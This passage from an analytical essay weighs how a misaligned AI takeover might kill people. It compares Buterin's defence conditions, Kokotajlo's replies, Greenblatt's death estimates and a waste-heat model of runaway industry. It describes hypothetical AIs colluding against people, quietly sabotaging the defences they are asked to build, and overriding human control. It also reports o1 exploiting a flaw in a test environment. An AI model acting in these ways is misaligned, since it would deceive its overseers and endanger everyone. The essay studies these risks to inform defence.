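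Deterrence therefore depends on what the survivors could do to the agent. If a few thousand people survived in bunkers, the attack would have failed to cause extinction, but they would not deter an agent with a worldwide robot industry. Rival AIs and independent armies that survived might deter it. An agent that expected people to shut it down anyway would also have little to lose by attacking.

### The three conditions behind Buterin's case

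Buterin says three things must be true for these defences to save more than a small community of hobbyists. Physical security must be run by local authorities, human or AI, that are not all under Consensus-1's control. Consensus-1 must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once. It must also not control what people read and hear so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

Buterin thinks local security could go either way. Some countries already have national police forces and others have local ones, and governments could buy open-source technology from several suppliers or rely on a single company. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, expects power to be far too concentrated by then. He imagines the leading companies merging with their competitors or driving them out of business, so that the AIs developing the new technology all work towards the same misaligned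 goals. He argues that even if France kept its grid safe from hackers, it would still have to defeat an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies.

Local control could also fail without a merger. In the same discussion, the researcher Lukas Finnveden points out that AIs from different companies might all be misaligned and cooperate against people. Another researcher, Tom Davidson, asks why they would not cooperate with people instead. One AI could expose the others in return for a reward, and people could back their promises with courts and contracts that an outlaw AI couldn't use. Finnveden favours offering such deals but thinks there is a less than 50 percent chance that people would offer enough, even if a large enough offer would work.

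Buterin acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most experts about defending against hacking. He accepts that an attacker with the only superintelligent bug-finder would find many weaknesses at first. But he argues that if defenders had similar tools, they could find the bugs before releasing their software, and eventually the programs that keep people alive would contain almost none. This is plausible for new software, but much less so for the old control systems in waterworks and power stations, which owners replace slowly. In the incidents of summer 2026, AI models got into real computer systems without permission even though defenders also had access to strong AI, which suggests that attackers still had the advantage then.

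Buterin wants people to resist persuasion by getting their information from many separate sources and having AI assistants that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. Equipping everyone would take too long, so he suggests starting with politicians, civil servants and programmers. Kokotajlo replies that in the story nobody has learned how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so a personal assistant might be working for the other side. Yudkowsky asks why, if defensive AI naturally keeps up, nobody had already built one that could talk people out of delusions chatbots had encouraged.

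Defenders who get their technology from AI also risk the AI sabotaging it. The researcher Abram Demski argues that allied AIs could fail to produce any defence that threatened their plans, or produce a poor version of it. Davidson thinks people could catch this by asking human experts to list promising defences and checking whether the AI had left out any good ones. Kokotajlo doubts that such evidence would persuade enough people, because an AI could run many impressive defence projects and neglect only those that mattered.

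Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagree about how far defenders could fall behind and still survive. Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead would probably be decisive. Davidson thinks it would matter little, because installing equipment across the world takes years. The effect of a lead depends on what is growing and how fast. If both sides' industries double every year, a six-month lead makes the leader's 1.4 times as large as the defender's, which the defender could survive, but if they double every month, the leader's is 64 times as large. In *AI 2027*, factories double about once a year, while the AIs do a year's worth of research every week, so a six-month lead would give a modest advantage in machines and an enormous one in ideas.

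Kokotajlo concedes that longer timelines would leave more room for defence, and that the real event would probably be messier than the one in the story, perhaps more like a war than a single strike. He also accepts that Buterin's three conditions could prevent a sudden total victory, but he doesn't accept that they would stop the AI from winning in the end.

All three conditions were at least partly true in late 2026, when no AI commanded the world's armies or controlled what everyone read. They would have to stay true as AI took over more of the work of governments, armies and the media. Humans could avoid extinction without winning a war, since one well-defended country could keep the species alive. But if a hostile agent controlled the rest of the world, that country would have to hold out for as long as the agent lasted.

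## Dying as a side effect of an industry that does not need people

A country could keep a hostile army out and still lose its harvests because factories elsewhere had heated the planet. If that industry kept growing after people had lost the power to stop it, it could also kill groups in hiding, even if the agent running it never searched for them or knew they existed.

### How people could lose what they live on

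The best-known argument for this outcome comes from Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) considers a superintelligence that neither likes nor dislikes people. More energy and matter would help it pursue almost any goal, and the living world contains both. It could burn the biosphere as fuel, and if it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze. Soares adds that it would want people out of the way because they might build a rival superintelligence, though killing them for that reason would be deliberate rather than a side effect.

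The biosphere holds little fuel for an industry of that size. All the plants, animals and microbes on Earth contain roughly 2 × 10²² joules, enough to run today's human economy for about 30 years. An industry 600 times larger would burn it all in under three weeks. In a reply to Soares, Paul Christiano calls the energy gained from burning the biosphere a rounding error. He thinks climate damage from rapid industrial growth is a more plausible cause of death than the loss of the Sun.

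Humans might also go extinct without any single AI taking over. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) tell a story in which companies buy software to help their managers, and the software gradually replaces the managers and then everyone else. Automated companies are faster and cheaper, so the others must automate or close. Eventually a group of mining, construction, energy, freight and manufacturing companies forms what the paper calls a production web, whose members can meet all of one another's needs.

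For some years people enjoy cheap goods. But the companies pursue a mixture of profit, size and market share that their software learned from human executives, and once they can trade among themselves, they lose nothing if people become worse off. By the time everyone agrees that the web of companies is harmful, people depend on it for basic needs and cannot switch it off. It uses up farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air. In the best ending, people still manage to shut it down, but they face decades of hardship.

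*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies disasters that kill all or almost all humans according to who, if anyone, meant to kill them. One of its five categories covers disasters that nobody intended. In the example story for this category, robots gain legal rights, take nearly all the jobs and come to outnumber human voters. Landowners find solar panels more profitable than crops, and pollution that is harmless to machines increases. Most of the remaining people die within a few years, mainly of starvation, though machines also deliberately kill some violent protesters.

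A hectare of wheat brings in perhaps $1,000 to $1,500 a year. A hectare densely covered with solar panels could generate about 2,600 megawatt-hours a year, worth nearly $80,000 at $30 per megawatt-hour. Most of that money pays for the panels, but a solar company can still outbid a farmer for the land. Farming continues because people want only so much electricity, but an industry that kept doubling would always need more.

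Higher food prices would normally bring land back into farming, but only if hungry people had money to spend. Ireland kept exporting food during the famine of the 1840s, while about a million people died. A government that still controlled its territory could ban building on farmland. In both stories, therefore, people lose political power before they lose their food.

### Extinctions that nobody intended

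Humans have wiped out other species in much this way. The baiji was a dolphin that lived only in China's Yangtze River. Fishing gear meant for other animals caught it, ships struck it, and dams and pollution damaged its habitat. There were probably several thousand in the 1950s, but a six-week search in late 2006 found none. China had legally protected the baiji decades earlier, but the protection did not stop the fishing and shipping that were killing it. The Xerces blue, a butterfly of San Francisco's sand dunes, disappeared in the early 1940s because the city had built over most of the dunes.

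Both animals lived in only one place. Habitat loss is much less dangerous to a widespread species with a broad diet, such as the crow or the red fox. Ecologists often estimate the number of species an area can support as *S* = *cA*ᶻ, where *A* is the area, *c* is a constant and *z* is typically about 0.25. By this rule, a region that loses 90 percent of its habitat eventually keeps about 56 percent of its species. Those with the widest ranges are the most likely to remain.

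People live on every continent and in almost every climate, so an industry would have to transform nearly the whole planet to destroy their habitat as San Francisco destroyed the butterfly's. People would also notice, and could sue, vote or sabotage the machines. The baiji is good evidence that indifference can kill a species, but weak evidence about how large an industry would have to be to drive humans extinct.

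### Land, water and air

The danger depends on how fast such an industry could grow. In *The AI industrial explosion* (2026), the physicist Damon Binder uses US government data on 398 sectors to work out how quickly factories, mines and power stations could reproduce themselves if robots and AI did all the work. With today's production methods, they could double in about a year, or about two years if people consumed part of the output. Binder expects that the present US economy would take several years to convert before it could grow this fast. *The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) also estimates a doubling time of about a year for robot factories.

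Humans use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (TW, or trillion watts). The table shows what would happen if an industry started at that rate and doubled its energy use every year. The assumed solar panel output is 30 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night.

| Limit | Energy use, TW | Years to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels cover an area equal to all the world's cropland | 480 | 4.6 |
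| Cooling by evaporation uses as much water as all rivers carry | 3,100 | 7.3 |
| Solar panels cover all land | 4,500 | 7.8 |
| Waste heat equals a tenth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs | 12,000 | 9.2 |

The industry could spare farms for a while by putting its panels in deserts and cooling its machines with seawater, but at this rate of growth it would fill the Sahara in less than four years.

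Oxygen would last much longer, although it features in Critch and Russell's story. Burning all of the world's coal resources, about 21 trillion tonnes, would use only about 4 percent of the oxygen in the atmosphere. People would barely notice the loss of oxygen, but the carbon dioxide would change the climate drastically.

### Heat

Nearly all the energy an industry uses ends up as heat, whatever the industry makes. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 TW of sunlight and radiates the same amount into space when its temperature is steady. If machines add heat from fuel or nuclear reactions, the planet warms until it radiates the extra heat as well. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate the warming with a formula equivalent to this one:

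Δ*T* = *T*₀[(1 + *Q*/*P*)^(1/4) − 1]

Here *T*₀ is the present average surface temperature of 288 kelvin (15 °C), *P* is the sunlight absorbed and *Q* is the added heat. Today's 20 TW warms the planet by about a hundredth of a degree. If the industry's power use doubled every year from that level, it would reach 12,000 TW, a tenth of the absorbed sunlight, in nine years and a few months. The formula then gives 288 × (1.1^(1/4) − 1), or about 7 °C of warming.

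The next table applies the formula to higher temperatures and slower growth. Human energy use has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1800, and the power demand of data centres has recently grown by about 15 percent a year.

| Average warming | Likely effect | Added heat, TW | Years, doubling yearly | Years at 15% growth | Years at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | Possible collapse of biodiversity | 10,000 | 9 | 45 | 315 |
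| 12 °C | Large areas too hot for people and most other mammals | 21,000 | 10 | 50 | 350 |
| 42 °C | The planet starts to lose its water to space | 87,000 | 12 | 60 | 420 |
| 85 °C | Average surface temperature reaches boiling point | 218,000 | 13 | 67 | 470 |

Seven degrees of warming would be disastrous for farming, but some people could probably survive by moving towards the poles. If the industry kept doubling every year, however, warming would reach 42 °C about three years later. The average surface temperature would then be 57 °C, and people could live only in cooled shelters with their own food and power.

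Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, also calculate that the Earth's surface would reach boiling point after 67 years if all human energy use grew by 15 percent a year. But by their figures, AI used only about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. If the growth started from AI's share alone, reaching boiling point would take about 40 years longer.

These calculations assume the energy does not come from sunlight falling on the Earth. Panels on the ground mostly collect energy that the planet would have absorbed anyway, and they warm it only because they are darker than whatever they cover. Balbi and Lingam put the extra heat from perfectly efficient panels at no more than 30 percent of the energy collected. Real panels produce more extra heat for the same amount of energy. If perfectly black panels covered the whole planet, it would warm by about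 27 °C.

The formula also leaves out feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, so the true warming could easily be two or three times as large. But the formula gives the final temperature, and the oceans take time to heat up, so with yearly doubling the actual warming would probably run a year or two behind the table.

### What could stop the growth

Fuel would be an early obstacle. Growing to 12,000 TW by yearly doubling would take about 550,000 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules). By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, the world's coal, oil, gas and uranium hold about 640,000 exajoules, nearly all of it in coal. If the industry burned that coal, the carbon dioxide would probably warm the planet more than the heat would. To grow much further, the industry would need reactors that get far more energy from uranium than today's do, or fusion, which is not yet used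 commercially to generate power. Fusion could run on deuterium, a form of hydrogen, and the oceans hold enough to supply 12,000 TW for about 40 million years.

Growth could also slow for other physical reasons. Binder estimates that building enough capital for an economy four times as large would largely exhaust the world's oil, and that an economy powered by solar or nuclear energy would double more slowly. In his model, growth is still rapid despite these limits and construction delays. But the 7 °C example requires nine doublings, and his estimates of rising mining costs cover only the first several.

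One reader of Binder's article asked who would buy all the output, since an economy under human control grows only as fast as people want more things. Another replied that automated factories could supply one another, as they do in Critch and Russell's story, and that countries in an arms race have no obvious stopping point. Binder says in an interview, Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, that competition would make restraint unstable, because a country that limited its industry might soon face a neighbour with ten times as many robots.

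Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, thinks AIs are unlikely to stay content with a little energy, because a company whose AI retired to the woods with one solar panel would build a more ambitious replacement. He also argues that training on hard problems makes AIs persistent. His example is OpenAI's model o1, which had to break into a computer program during a security test. The program had failed to start, so o1 found a flaw in the test system, started the program itself and had it print the answer. This shows persistence at a set task, but it is weak evidence that an AI would want unlimited energy.

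Machines would themselves benefit from keeping the Earth cool, since chips and engines work less efficiently in the heat. They could shade the Earth or move into space, where they would have far more sunlight and could shed their heat without warming the Earth. Companies are already planning data centres in orbit. Nachtrieb and Smith present collecting solar energy in space as the obvious next step, though Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would profit from it. If industry moved into space early, it might avoid overheating the Earth but later block its sunlight.

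People would have their best chance of stopping the growth in the first few years, when they would get almost no warning from waste heat. After three yearly doublings, the industry would use eight times as much energy as all of humanity does now and warm the planet by about a tenth of a degree. Rising land prices and rapid construction would be much clearer signs.

### What it would cost to spare people

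Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on deaths from a takeover, agrees that unrestrained industrial growth would kill everyone. His main objection is that an AI could avoid this while giving up very little. He expects keeping people alive to delay the growth by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. Most of the resources an AI could ever use are in other star systems and galaxies, which will stay within reach for billions of years, so the AI would lose less than a billionth of the total through the delay.

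An AI that cared about people only slightly might still keep them alive. Greenblatt thinks it could learn to care this much in training, or could keep people alive because someone else, perhaps an alien civilisation it expects to meet, would reward it for doing so. Christiano notes that people already spend more than a trillionth of their income, about $100 a year for all of humanity, on many causes that matter little to them, such as preserving wild places or respecting other people's gods.

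Yudkowsky replies that an AI would need a reason to let sunlight reach the Earth, even if it gave up very little energy by doing so. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. He compares asking an AI to leave a gap for that light in a shell of solar collectors to asking Bernard Arnault, then worth about $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't send $77 to everyone who asks.

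People also could not count on their work being worth enough to support them. The economic result that a country can gain by trading with a less productive one assumes that both countries continue to exist. A horse can be useful and still cost more to feed than its work is worth. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in about 1915 and about 3 million in 1960, after cars and tractors had replaced most of them. People keep many of the remaining horses because they like them.

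Yudkowsky's own figures support the claim that sparing people would take only a small share of an AI's resources. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts. Growing their food under lamps might take a hundred times as much power, which is still less than a thousandth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. He and Greenblatt therefore disagree mainly about whether the AI would care at all. Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as fully aligning it with human values.

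The comparison with Arnault's $77 is somewhat unfair, because people would have built the AI and trained it largely on their own writing. That makes them a likely subject of its preferences, rather than a cause picked at random from billions. Those preferences could still be bad for people, since an AI that wanted something loosely resembling humans might replace them with a version it preferred.

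### When a small motive is not enough

A slight preference for keeping people alive might not protect the Earth. An AI might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter. Greenblatt also gives several cases in which the preference would fail altogether.

The AI might be impatient. If it valued everything 10 percent less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce the value of what it wanted by almost 1 percent, which is millions of times more than a billionth. But impatient AIs are also less likely to attempt a takeover that takes years, and more willing to accept a deal from humans.

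Competition could similarly make an AI lose more by sparing humans. If two equal rivals both double their industries every year, a one-month delay leaves the delayed rival about 6 percent smaller than the other. Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humans to die after a takeover, because a few days' delay could decide who gets most of the resources. Soares doubts that such contests would last long, since he expects one AI to gain a decisive lead quickly.

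An AI that cared slightly about keeping people alive might also never get around to it. People and organisations often neglect goals that require few resources but matter little to them, as China's treatment of the baiji, a river dolphin, suggests. Greenblatt thinks an AI planning a huge industrial expansion might manage small priorities better than people do, and considers such neglect plausible but unlikely.

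Finally, a small preference for keeping humans alive would do little for people who stood in the AI's way during the takeover. A weak AI might have to kill many people to win or to make its threats believable, while a much stronger one could protect everyone with negligible effort.

### Estimates of extinction and of deaths

Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction at about 25 percent if misaligned AIs take over, based on separate estimates for three causes of death. He thinks it 85 percent likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about 20 percent likely that such a motive would not be enough, which leaves about a 30 percent chance that no motive protects people. Because the AIs might care a lot about people or might not want rapid growth, he puts the chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity slightly lower, at 25 percent. Some people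 survive in part of those cases, so he puts the chance of extinction from industrial growth at 15 percent. He adds about 4 percent for AIs that actively want people dead or changed beyond recognition, and about 5 percent for the takeover itself.

Greenblatt also expects about half of the people now alive to die. About half of those expected deaths come from the 25 percent chance of extinction. The rest come from the other 75 percent of cases, in which he expects about 35 percent of people to die on average. In an earlier discussion, he put the chance of extinction at about one in three.

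The result depends heavily on the 85 percent estimate. One reader of Greenblatt's notes agreed with the basic reasoning but put the chance of even a small motive at no more than 10 to 15 percent. With that figure and the same 20 percent failure rate, people would have about a one in ten chance of being spared, before Greenblatt's other adjustments.

In his reply to Soares, Christiano estimated a roughly 50 percent chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths, which is a much weaker condition than extinction.

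The researcher John Clark Levin expects a takeover to kill either nearly everyone or relatively few people. In 2026 he gave a 29 percent chance that AI will cause extinction or leave only a tiny, powerless remnant, an 8 percent chance that it will kill between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it will kill fewer than 1 percent. These figures include the possibility that no takeover happens. If one does, he expects about 89 percent of people to die.

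Levin argues that people would fight back if the oceans began to boil, so an AI would have to defeat them completely or lose. Armies, hospitals and power grids hold deaths down until they fail, and then deaths rise suddenly. He compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

But unlike a plane crash, which involves everyone on board, a worldwide loss of industry could kill billions of people and still spare hundreds of millions of small farmers. Levin's argument is stronger if the AI stays in control afterwards, because the survivors would then live only as long as it let them.

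The lowest estimates come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, gave a median of 0.38 percent. Both groups thought AI was several times more likely to kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period than to cause extinction.

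| Who | What they estimated | Only if AI takes over? | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Every human dead within 300 years of the takeover | Yes | 25% |
| Greenblatt | Average share of people now alive who die | Yes | 50% |
| Christiano | Billions of deaths | Yes | About 50% |
| Levin | Extinction, or a tiny remnant under total control | No | 29% |
| Levin | Average share of people who die | Yes | 89% |
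| Tournament's AI experts | Fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 because of AI | No | 3% |
| Tournament's superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 because of AI | No | 0.38% |

Some of these figures are closer than they look. If the chance of a takeover is 12 percent, Greenblatt's 25 percent implies a 3 percent chance of extinction overall, the same as the experts' estimate. If the chance of a takeover is 1.5 percent, the result is close to the superforecasters' figure. The estimates still have different time limits.

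Yudkowsky and Soares are far more pessimistic. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that if people rush to build smarter-than-human AI, it will most likely consume the Earth for resources and wipe them out. Hubinger's September 2026 figure of more than 10 percent within ten years falls between their estimate and the tournament's.

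Many forecasters in the tournament gave low estimates because they thought it extremely hard to kill people in remote places and saw little reason for an AI to try. But an industry that overheats the whole planet would kill those people too, without an AI having to target them. Forecasters who doubted that such an industry could exist by 2100 had a better reason for a low estimate.

The tournament also ended before ChatGPT came out, and its participants underestimated how fast AI would improve. The median superforecaster gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the median expert gave 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The forecasters probably also expected capable agents to arrive later than they will, though their error about mathematics doesn't mean they misjudged how hard people are to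 kill.
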